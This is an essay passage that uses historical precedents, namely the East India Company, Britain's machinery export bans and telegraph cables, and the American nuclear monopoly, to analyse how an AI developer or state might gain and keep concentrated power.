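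One of the East India Company's advantages was a tax exemption. In 1717 the Mughal emperor, who ruled most of India at least in name, let the Company trade in Bengal free of customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year. If the duty was 5%, a bale of cloth that cost the Company 100 rupees would have cost an Indian merchant 105. The Company's employees also used its duty-free passes for their own private trade, which cost Bengal's government revenue and angered its rulers.

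In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it, then joined a plot against Siraj ud-Daulah with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers. The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, including 2,100 Indian soldiers called sepoys, and Siraj ud-Daulah had about 50,000. Most of Siraj ud-Daulah's army did not fight, because its commanders had joined the plot. The Company lost fewer than 30 men, and Mir Jafar became the new ruler and owed the Company enormous sums.

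The Company soon replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who proved less obedient. In 1763 he abolished the internal duties for everyone, which made the Company's exemption worthless because its Indian competitors no longer paid them either. Like the treasure hunter's tip, the exemption had been valuable only because other people did not have it. The Company's council in Calcutta demanded that he restore the duties on Indian merchants, and the quarrel led to war. In 1764 the Company's army defeated him at Buxar, along with the Mughal emperor and a neighbouring ruler.

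The following year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring regions in return for an annual payment. According to History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study*, the Company had by then taken the emperor under its protection. It still ruled in his name, which made it easier for Indian officials to keep working much as before.

Before it gained the right to collect taxes, the Company shipped silver to India to pay for goods. Afterwards, as National Geographic's *Queen Elizabeth I and her armada* explains, it could buy Indian goods with Indian taxes and sell them in England. Taxes also paid for soldiers, who conquered more land, which yielded more taxes. Indian bankers lent to the Company because it had a dependable income, and the loans helped it pay its troops on time. By 1803, Clive's army of about 3,000 had grown to some 200,000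 soldiers, most of them Indian, and was about twice the size of the British army.

NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, a Hindi report on Dalrymple's essay, says that the Company raised tax rates in Bengal even during the famine of 1769–70. The famine killed at least a million people, and some estimates are as high as ten million. The Company's treatment of Bengal easily meets Stead and Hobbs's standard of severe disempowerment, since people there had no way to remove the Company or appeal against its decisions.

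### How much better information mattered

Superior military knowledge clearly helped the Company, but only for a while. According to OER Project's *The East India Company*, Europeans had better guns and strategies than the Mughals from about 1750 to 1780. This knowledge was hard to keep exclusive because Indian rulers could hire people who had the same skills, and one group of rebels had recruited 200 French soldiers.

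The Company used those thirty years to acquire Bengal's tax revenue, which kept coming in after its rivals had bought similar cannons and hired European officers. The Company could then win by paying more soldiers for longer. An AI developer could similarly use a short lead in software to buy chips, land or power stations, which would still be useful after competitors had copied the software.

Political information mattered more than military knowledge at Plassey. Clive could risk 3,100 men against 50,000 because the plotters had promised that much of the other army would not fight, though he was still unsure that they would keep their word. He got this information from people in Bengal who had their own reasons to want a new ruler. It would have been little use to someone without an army, or without money to promise.

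In other areas the Company knew less than the people it governed. Local officials worked out who owed how much tax on which field. According to an interview transcript from the Historical Association, the colonial state relied on Indian practices where it could, particularly those concerning property. Like the conquerors of Mexico, the Company took over a working system of government that it could not have designed itself.

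The Company's employees in India had their clearest information advantage over their superiors in London. The head office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century. A letter took around six months to arrive by sea, so a director who asked a question might wait a year for the answer, and the men in Calcutta could start and finish a war in that time. They held much of the real authority, even though the directors were formally in charge. Parliament had even less direct access to the evidence, roughly like a legislature today that learns about an AI developer's internal models from the developer.

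### How Parliament regained control

For several years, British politicians mostly treated Bengal as a source of money. Shareholders expected huge profits from its taxes, and the directors raised the dividend to 12.5%. But the army was expensive, the famine had damaged Bengal, whose taxes paid for the army, and the Company had warehouses full of unsold tea. When a banking crisis hit London in June 1772, the Company could no longer borrow enough to meet its debts and had to ask the government for help.

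Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773. Sibree, in a review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*, calls this the first corporate bailout in history. The loan gave ministers a reason to interfere and a strong bargaining position, and they attached conditions to it. Over the next 85 years Parliament took away the Company's powers in stages.

| Act | Main change | What the Company kept | Years since it gained Bengal's taxes |
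|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta; made directors show ministers their letters from India about government and taxes | Territory, army and monopoly | 8 |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control that could read and change the directors' orders | Trade, and most appointments | 19 |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The China trade, the tea trade and the government of India | 48 |
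| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | The government of India | 68 |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown | A dividend for shareholders | 93 |

The first two Acts dealt largely with information. Ministers could not supervise a government whose letters they had no right to read, so they obtained that right before they tried to direct it. The Act of 1784 also let them rewrite the instructions. Neither measure made letters travel faster, and officials in India continued to start wars that London had not approved.

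Dalrymple starts his account of Parliament's response later, with the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general. The trial opened in February 1788, after Parliament had already passed two of the Acts. ProMarket recounts that Edmund Burke argued there that no legitimate government could delegate absolute sovereignty. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings after seven years, though the trial may have changed what people thought a company should be allowed to do.

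Self-interest helps to explain the delay. In 1693 a parliamentary inquiry found that the Company was buying influence with shares, and the Company afterwards turned to supporting friendly candidates. Dalrymple writes that around 40% of members of Parliament owned its stock. According to NDTV's summary of his essay, about a quarter either owned stock or drew a salary from the Company in the 1770s. Even a quarter of members with such an interest would have made strict regulation difficult. By the end of the century, the Company was also spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to a quarter of government spending, so ministers could not easily let it collapse.

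The East India Company's shareholders did well even as it lost its powers. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, and charged it to Indian taxpayers. The payments continued after the Company's rule ended, until it dissolved in 1874.

The final transfer followed a rebellion that began among the Company's sepoys in 1857. Common Dreams reports Dalrymple's view that the British government acted because it feared the Company's greed would lose Britain its most valuable colony. Parliament regained control, but for Britain's benefit, and Indians remained under foreign rule until 1947. Anyone who proposes to end a private monopoly by giving it to a government has to consider who will control that government.

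In the 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking other people's. The East India Company did take other people's assets when it seized the revenues of Bengal, and the British state confiscated its territories about ninety years later.

### The claim about world trade

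Writers who compare technology companies with the East India Company often say that the Company once controlled half of world trade. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay in international law, makes this claim about the early nineteenth century. A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *East India Company* article makes it about the mid-1700s and early 1800s.

It is almost certainly wrong. National Geographic gives a much smaller figure, almost half of Britain's trade. The Company's share of world trade would then be about half of whatever share Britain had, so it could have reached 50% only if Britain had conducted all the trade in the world. An article in The Wire argues that Britain dominated world trade in 1808 far more than the United States did in 1948 or China does today. But even if Britain's share was as high as a third, the Company's would have been

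½ × ⅓ = ⅙

or about 17%. (This leaves out what the Company traded between Asian ports, which would add a little.) The figure for Britain may itself be too high, because Britain also traded heavily with Europe and the Americas.

Dalrymple makes a narrower claim about one route, that the Company controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage carried between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Even that figure seems high, given that the Act of 1813 had opened trade with India to private merchants. Exaggerating the Company's share of trade matters because it makes the Company's power look like a result of market share. Most of its power came from taxes and soldiers, and a modern company could have a larger market share than the Company ever had without having either.

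### Dalrymple's comparison with technology companies

Dalrymple argues that the largest technology companies are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its height. Nvidia, with some 42,000 employees, has a market value of over $5 trillion, roughly the annual output of Germany. SpaceX's share of everything launched into orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to about three-quarters in 2025. He compares this with the old companies' hold on the sea routes to Asia. Both are chokepoints, parts of a network that others must use and that the owner can stop them from using.

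The comparison with Germany is weaker than it looks because it sets a company's market value, which is the price investors put on all its future profits, against what a country produces in a single year. By 80,000 Hours' measure, no company earns even 1% of world output.

The largest difference is that the East India Company had an army. Dalrymple accepts that technology companies have none, but he points to their growing military role. After Russian strikes destroyed Ukraine's communications in 2022, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, connected Ukrainian drones and front-line troops. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit.

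This argument gained force in October 2026, when SpaceX limited the military version of Starlink in Ukraine, causing drones to lose their connection above roughly 160 kilometres per hour. Tewari's *Will Tech Oligarchies Be The Death Of The Nation-state?* reports a commander's estimate that the limit cost his unit over a million dollars and delayed missions by three days. Notes from the Circus' *Too Big to Nationalize* cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Elon Musk imposed the limit himself. Officials disagreed about whether he had consulted the Trump administration first. SpaceX could weaken an army by withholding a service, but it could not have occupied a province and collected its taxes, as the East India Company did.

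Technology companies don't govern territory either. A farmer in Bengal could not choose a different tax collector, but a business that dislikes its AI provider can usually switch to another. If one developer got so far ahead that its customers had no good alternative, they would be more like the farmer, although they could still complain to their government.

The Company's charter gave it a legal monopoly that no AI developer has. But from 1793 the charter expired every twenty years, so ministers could regularly demand concessions for renewing it. They used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end the Company's monopolies and then its trade. An ordinary modern corporation has no expiry date, so a legislature that wants to change the terms has no scheduled occasion to do so and usually faces determined lobbying. Dalrymple notes that the biggest technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying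 the US government in the first half of 2025 and employed about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

AI developers depend on their home state at least as much as the Company did, and the state can reach them much more easily. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its new models three days after their release, and Anthropic complied at once. Parliament took eight years to pass its first law on the government of Bengal. The US government's speed is only partly reassuring, because a government that can restrict a developer so quickly can also quickly take the developer's capabilities for itself.

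According to Common Dreams, Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations" and that governments still have the means but lack the nerve. The Company's history shows that a state can do this, though it took nearly a century. It also suggests that nerve was not enough. Parliament acted in 1773 because the Company had run out of money, and in 1858 because its soldiers had rebelled. A profitable AI company might never need a bailout, and if AI replaced its soldiers or officials, those people could not rebel.

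## Britain's machinery export ban and its telegraph cables

While Parliament was slowly taking back power from the East India Company, it also tried to stop Britain's new industrial techniques from leaving the country, but foreigners copied the most important ones within a few decades. Britain's later advantage in undersea telegraph cables lasted longer, because a rival who understood how cables worked might still have to send messages through one that Britain controlled.

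### The laws on artisans and machines

David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) lists ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. The laws covered clocks, glass, pottery and metalwork as well as textiles. An Act of 1718 punished anyone who enticed a craftsman abroad, and a craftsman who ignored an official order to come home could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1749 Parliament made it a crime to entice away a worker in any trade. Later Acts banned the export of equipment for making cotton and linen, and eventually the export of models and plans of that equipment.

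An official notice in The Gazette set out the penalties for exporting tools used to make wool or silk. The exporter lost the tools and was fined £200. A captain who knowingly let them aboard was fined £100, and the captain of a naval ship also lost his job. The customs officer who seized the tools received half the proceeds.

The ban was meant to stop foreigners from using British machines to compete with British manufacturers. The mathematician Charles Babbage objected in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter he wrote in the early 1830s, that this sacrificed the machine makers. Parliament had noticed the harm to toolmakers much earlier. In 1775 and 1786 it exempted some kinds of cards, the wire brushes that straighten fibres before spinning, to reduce unemployment.

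In the early years, people who understood the machines were scarcer than the machines. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in 1774 and built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia. But he failed to assemble a spinning mule, a more complicated machine, that arrived there from England in 1783. Others copied only part of a design. In 1790, William Pollard applied for an American patent on a spinning frame based on the one Richard Arkwright had patented in Britain in 1769. Arkwright's frame stretched the cotton with four pairs of rollers, but Pollard's drawing seems to show only two, which would have seriously limited the machine. Pollard did, however, include two English improvements newer than Arkwright's patent.

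### How the techniques got out

Samuel Slater had learned to run Arkwright's machinery as an apprentice in Derbyshire. He read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded John Hague, a machine builder who received £100, and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He left for America in 1789, landed in New York and, as Jeremy notes, went north to Rhode Island instead of south to Philadelphia. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered cotton mill running at Pawtucket.

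That was 21 years after Arkwright's patent, a long lead compared with those of AI developers, who measure theirs in months. The ban doesn't fully explain the delay. Jeremy thinks the timing depended on market forces, technical difficulties, and the people who encouraged or obstructed the transfer.

Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, got the design of the power loom during a visit to Britain in 1810–11. Unlike Slater, he was not a mechanic, and after he returned he relied on one, Paul Moody, to help him build a working loom from what he had seen. By 1814 their factory at Waltham, Massachusetts, was spinning and weaving cotton under one roof.

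French manufacturers recruited more systematically. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French agents visited English workshops, probably at meal or closing times, and offered high wages. Employers then used contracts, debts and a passport system to keep the workers in France. But some employers sent workers back to England to get the latest machines and recruit more colleagues. In 1788 Pennsylvania passed its own two-year restriction on exporting machines. Immigrants had only recently brought or built several of them.

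Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from government records that British officials showed great ingenuity in trying to enforce the laws, but that the policy became more and more contradictory and unenforceable. A worker could lie about his trade. Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston, wrote to his mother in 1817 that the customs officers there had asked whether he got out of England by swearing a false oath. He quoted a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, not whoever takes it, and the officers laughed and wrote the line down.

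Machines were harder to hide than skills, but smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, mentions that exporters could buy insurance against discovery. If customs officers caught one shipment in ten, an insurer would have to charge about 10% of the machine's value, plus something for fines and profit. For anyone who could afford the premium, the ban then worked like a moderate export tax.

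The number of people who knew a technique probably mattered more than how strict the law was. Suppose 500 mechanics understand a machine and each has a 1% chance of emigrating in any year. About five leave each year, and the first leaves after ten weeks on average. If the law stops nine in ten of them, the average wait rises to two years. If only five mechanics understand the machine, the average wait is 20 years without any law. These numbers are invented, and not every emigrant could build a mill. But Britain needed more than five mechanics to run its cotton industry, and the more widely it used its machines, the more people it had to teach who could then emigrate.

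### Repeal

At first, the knowledge the government needed to guard was in the heads of individual craftsmen. Later it was divided among teams of specialists, and later still much of it was built into machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough for less skilled workers to assemble them. British policy was slow to adapt, and experts disagreed about how far the change had gone. In the 1820s Henry Maudslay, a London engineer who had pioneered such tools, thought the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought the French would need a full-size machine. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French already had English machines and had failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects Maudslay overestimated what foreigners could do without tools like his.

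In 1824 Parliament let workers emigrate freely but kept the ban on exporting many kinds of machine. In a debate the following June, recorded in Hansard, William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, said he could not see why Britain should treat a machine differently from a mechanic, who was now free to leave. Another member, Joseph Hume, said smugglers were already exporting machinery of all kinds, and that the Board of Trade was licensing exports which the law forbade. Manufacturers in Nottingham had petitioned to keep the ban, warning that if their machines could go abroad they would have to become "citizens of the world" and follow them. Hume replied that opponents of repeal had not produced a single fact to support their fears, even though the committee studying the question had invited them to send witnesses.

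By 1826, the ban may have been spreading the knowledge it was meant to contain. According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member told the Commons that year that Britain could have supplied the world with machines, but that its best machine-makers were instead moving abroad to build them. He wanted repeal and so had a reason to exaggerate, but the ban did give machine-makers an incentive to leave. Parliament removed the controls on machinery in 1843.

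Britain was still the world's leading industrial economy at that point, more than fifty years after Slater's departure. Its manufacturers had grown rich by selling cheap cloth made on the machines, and withholding the machines probably added little. Huskisson and Hume both suspected that the country's superiority had other causes.

### First possession and wide diffusion

One of those causes may be how widely Britain used its new techniques at home. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) studies how technological revolutions change which country is strongest. He emphasises general-purpose technologies, foundational advances like electricity that can improve most of an economy, but only after spreading for a long time. In his account, the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology best, whether or not it had the technology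 first. The more usual explanation is that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton or chemicals.

Suppose one country invents a technique that doubles productivity, but only 5% of its economy adopts it, so its output rises by 5%. A second country gets a worse version that raises productivity by 50%, but 40% of its economy adopts it, so its output rises by 20%.

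Ding tests the argument in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss in a review roundtable. His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions:

- Britain led the first because it had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Its trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped factories and mechanisation to spread.
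- In the late nineteenth century Germany had the star chemists, but the United States spread basic chemical processes and machine tools across many more industries, and it was the United States that overtook Britain.
- Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected Japan to overtake America, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and it never happened.

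The Japanese case is probably the most useful of these, because Japan had the lead and did not get the power. Ding also compares a larger group of countries statistically. He applies the argument to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China, because its computer specialists are spread more widely through the economy. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he again puts implementation ahead of innovation.

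Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but thinks it offers little help in advance, because nobody can be sure which new technology will be general-purpose. He also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread technology well, since otherwise it is too easy to conclude that a country's institutions were good because it succeeded.

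Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers, and whether its ability to copy itself might therefore drive its diffusion. They only raise the question, but it suggests a serious reply to Ding. Electricity took decades to raise productivity partly because factories had to train engineers and rearrange their machines. If an AI system can do the engineering itself, its owner might not need a large trained workforce across the country. The owner could run another hundred thousand copies instead, perhaps while keeping the system inside the owner's data centres.

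The reply is strongest for software and for research that needs no laboratory. It is weaker where other people have to change what they do or somebody has to build a factory first. AI could help plan the factory, but the factory would still need land, equipment and permission. So Ding's argument probably holds for most of the economy until robots are cheap and plentiful, though it may already be weaker for AI research.

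If Ding is right, a developer or government that keeps its best AI to itself gives up most of the economic benefit. That makes hoarding less worrying as a national strategy over several decades. But a small group inside a country might still prefer a large share of power in a poorer country to a small share in a richer one. Ding's argument also doesn't cover a holder who needs only a few months to do something irreversible.

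### A network that others had to use

Engineers in several countries could build a telegraph line, so knowledge of telegraphy was never very exclusive. But undersea cables also required a lot of money, specialised ships, landing sites, and an insulator that would survive on the seabed. The best insulator was gutta-percha, a tree gum from South-East Asia that was traded largely through the British port of Singapore. In 1892 British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables, and a few years later they owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships.

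The government wanted a telegraph route that no foreign power could interrupt. The cables of the All-Red Line, named for the colour of British territory on maps, came ashore only on that territory. The last link, across the Pacific from Canada to Australia and New Zealand, opened in 1902. Officials estimated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

aashishreddy, who compares the network with AI in an essay on Substack, argues that Britain could put pressure on other countries without a treaty or an open threat. It could do so through routing, prices and censorship, which were easy to adjust and easy to deny. Because large networks attract more traffic, the hub also tended to strengthen itself.

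On 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war on Germany, the British cable ship Alert cut five German cables in the English Channel. The cables had linked Germany to Spain, the Azores and, through the Azores, the United States. Germany then depended on radio for long-distance messages, which anyone could listen to, and on neutral countries' cables, many of which ran through British territory.

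### The Zimmermann telegram

One of those lines belonged to the American government. President Woodrow Wilson, who was trying to arrange peace talks, let German diplomats send coded messages over it. The line ran through London, where British codebreakers were copying the traffic.

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used it to send his ambassador in Washington a message to forward to Mexico. Germany was about to start sinking neutral ships without warning and hoped the United States would stay out of the war. If the United States joined the war, Zimmermann proposed an alliance in which Mexico would receive money and reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The codebreakers of Room 40, a section of the British navy's headquarters, could read part of the message by the next day.

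The telegram was very valuable to Britain, which badly wanted American help. But showing it to the Americans would reveal to Germany that Britain could read its codes, and to Washington that Britain was spying on American diplomatic messages. So the head of naval intelligence, Reginald Hall, waited several weeks while he looked for another source that Britain could claim for it.

He guessed that the German embassy in Washington had sent the message on to Mexico by ordinary commercial telegraph. A British agent obtained that copy in Mexico City. It had a different date and heading from the original, and the embassy had used an older code that Room 40 had mostly solved. Britain gave the American ambassador this version on 23 February. The American government then found the coded telegram in Western Union's files, and a British codebreaker helped an American diplomat decode it at the American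 embassy in London. Wilson's officials could check the evidence themselves and truthfully say that an American had decoded it.

Newspapers printed the story on 1 March. The Germans looked for a leak on the American side of the Atlantic, as Hall had intended, and Zimmermann soon admitted the message was real. Congress declared war on 6 April, although German submarine attacks probably influenced that decision at least as much as the telegram did.

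Hall's delay makes sense as an expected-value calculation. Suppose a secret source is worth £1 million a month and would last another 20 months. Acting on one message would gain £5 million but carry a 50% chance of revealing the source. The expected loss is 0.5 × £20 million = £10 million, so it is better to do nothing. If a cover story cuts the risk to 10%, the expected loss falls to £2 million and it is better to act.

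The owner of an unreleased AI model might have the same difficulty, since a trader or government that keeps guessing right will make its rivals suspicious. The owner may have to pass up some of the opportunities the model finds, or credit them to an ordinary human source.

### Watching users and cutting them off

Britain used its position on the telegraph network to read Germany's messages and to block them. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes these as two general kinds of power that come with control of a hub, a point through which much of a network's traffic has to pass. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to learn from that traffic, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it.

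Denying a rival access to a communications network can conflict with spying on it, because a rival without access no longer sends messages worth reading. Britain avoided this problem in 1914 by destroying the cables it could not monitor, which left Germany to use routes where Britain could intercept its messages.

Farrell and Newman argue that hubs usually grow without anyone planning to use them as weapons. New users prefer the network with the most members, and companies save money by routing traffic through a few places. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal or physical control over it and domestic institutions that let it use that control. Their main modern examples show why both conditions matter. The United States and its allies can monitor SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, and can also exclude banks from it. They found that on the internet,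 American law let the government demand information from the big companies, but the government had no comparable way to cut another country off.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an attempt to use a chokepoint, and the doubts about its legality concerned exactly these domestic institutions.

### What limited Britain's leverage

Britain's use of its cable network as a weapon encouraged other countries to stop relying on it. When Britain censored telegrams at Aden during the Boer War, which began in 1899, France and Germany wanted their own cables more. Germany's share of the world's cables rose from about 2% in 1892 to 7% in 1908, but this gave it little protection because so many of its cables went through the English Channel. A rival network helps only if the hub's owner cannot reach it.

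According to the historian Heidi Tworek, whom Farrell and Newman cite, Germany developed wireless technology in response to Britain's control of cables. Britain could not cut a radio signal as it could a cable in the Channel, but it could listen to one, so radio protected Germany from being cut off but made surveillance easier. Only good codes could keep messages secret, and captured codebooks helped the British read Germany's coded messages.

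The British share of the world's cables had fallen to about 43% by 1923. Later that decade, short-wave radio became cheap enough to take much of the cable companies' business, and in 1929 the companies merged with Marconi's radio company. Other countries' dependence on British cables had been obvious since at least the 1890s, but escaping it took several decades and a new technology.

Leaving one hub can also create another. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system for banks. Its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using SWIFT. The cooperative kept a competitor from gaining that power, but governments could use the network against some of the banks.

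### Copyable and hub-like parts of AI

An AI business contains some things that resemble Slater's knowledge and others that resemble a cable.

| Part of an AI business | Nearest British precedent | What a rival needs to do without the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | A mechanic's skill | Someone who knows the method, or good enough clues |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | A full-size machine to copy | The file and the hardware to run it |
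| Outputs | Cloth | Nothing more, once it has the answer |
| Computing power | Cables and cable ships | Chips, electricity, money and time |
| Hosted access | A telegraph service | Another model that is good enough |
| Usage records | Telegrams passing through London | A provider that can't read or won't keep the questions |

Methods are likely to leak most easily, because staff change jobs and nobody can search their memories. If AI ran the research, developers would be closer to the case of the five mechanics. Until then, they have to rely on keeping people quiet, as the United States tried to do with its atomic scientists.

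A model's weights are unusual because one stolen copy contains everything the model can do. Hague could not use his imported spinning mule because he had nobody who understood it, whereas a thief might learn much about running a copied model from the model itself. But a company can keep weights in a few well-guarded places, while Britain's looms were spread across hundreds of mills. A thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, so control of a computing hub can protect a technique that would otherwise be easy to copy.

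A weaver could examine British cloth for years without working out how the loom was made, but a competitor can reproduce some of an AI model's ability by training another model on its answers. This method, called distillation, may require a very large number of answers.

Hosted access is a weaker chokepoint than the cables were. A telegraph network became more useful as more people joined it, while a customer who asks a model to check a contract gains little from the model's other customers. Farrell and Newman doubt that their argument applies to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. AI answers are fairly close to such a commodity as long as several developers sell similar models. If one developer were years ahead, or if all of them depended on the same few owners of chips and data centres, the comparison with cables would be much stronger. aashishreddy worries about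 countries becoming "model-taker" economies, which depend on foreign models and computing power that others can restrict or withdraw. He recommends that they use several suppliers and keep some capacity of their own or with allies.

Records of AI use could be more useful for surveillance than the telegraph cables were. A bank could send its telegrams in code, and the cable company could deliver them without being able to read them, but an ordinary AI service has to process a question in readable form to answer it. A drug company's questions might reveal which disease it is working on, which compounds have failed and how soon it expects results. Contracts and privacy laws can forbid a provider to look at customers' questions, and special hardware can make it harder to do so, but a customer would have trouble checking that these protections worked.

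An AI developer can sell access to a model without handing it over, but British mill owners had no equivalent. Lowell had to see a loom before he could build one, and he would have learned much less if he could only have sent cotton to Manchester and received cloth back. An AI developer's usage records may also reveal that a customer is trying to copy the model.

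## The American nuclear monopoly and the plan for international control

Britain's rivals always had some machines and cables of their own, but from July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not take over the world, and in 1948 it could not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. Writers on advanced AI cite those four years more than any other precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

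### Could not, or would not

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom then asks whether anyone with such an advantage would use it to create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. His example is the American nuclear monopoly, though he calls it only "vaguely analogous". He thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have built one.

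America did not dominate the world during its four-year nuclear monopoly, either because it lacked the means or because it held back. The first explanation is reassuring about technological leads in general, since it suggests that even sole possession of an extraordinary weapon for four years may not be enough. Under the second, the outcome depended on the character of one government, and a different holder might behave differently.

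Bostrom also measured how far the slower superpower was behind in six technologies that both considered important. The gap was 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and between one and four months for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. The atomic monopoly was therefore one of the longer leads. He adds that British government codebreakers knew two of the main mathematical ideas behind modern encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them, and that there is little sign Britain gained much power from this.

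### How many bombs there were

On 3 April 1947, the members of the new Atomic Energy Commission went to the White House to tell President Truman how many bombs he had. Their written report left the number blank, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, said it aloud. Truman was visibly shocked, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. The commissioners also reported that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. The reactors that made plutonium were in a precarious state.

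*The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that the armed forces thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The actual stockpile, whose size the Department of Energy (1993) has since declassified, was far smaller.

| Year | Bombs | Share of the 400 | Bombs, by Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.5% | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 2% | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 3% | 32 |
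| 1948 | 50 | 13% | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 43% | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 75% | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 110% | 549 |

The last column comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. The department's count is probably better, since the department inherited the bomb makers' records, and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers to the 1993 release for the years before 1962. But in both counts, the stockpile did not reach 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

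The bombs were also hard to deliver. Each weighed about 4.5 tonnes and took a trained team about two days to assemble. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry one, all based in New Mexico, and their crews had poor maps of the Soviet interior. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

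For most of the monopoly, the United States probably could not have conquered the Soviet Union with atomic bombs alone. It had exclusive knowledge of how to make the weapon, but it needed several more years to build an arsenal. An AI developer might need much less time, because it can copy a finished model onto as many computers as it can get. But it would still have to build any factories or weapons the model designed.

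### How long Americans thought it would last

The American lead lasted 49 months, from the first American test to the first Soviet one. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collect the forecasts that officials and scientists made at the time.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
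| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65, if it worked in secret |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| The CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |

Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

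Gordin noticed that the people with the most secret information tended to be the most wrong about how long the monopoly would last. Groves knew, as most outsiders did not, that an Anglo-American trust he had helped set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He reasonably concluded that the Soviet Union would struggle to find any. But uranium turned out to be fairly common; few people had looked for it before the war because hardly anyone had wanted it. He also underestimated how much of the ruined Soviet economy Stalin could force into a single project.

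American analysts had better evidence and discounted it. Steury describes reports from a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By early 1947, the factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make about 60 tons a month. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore.

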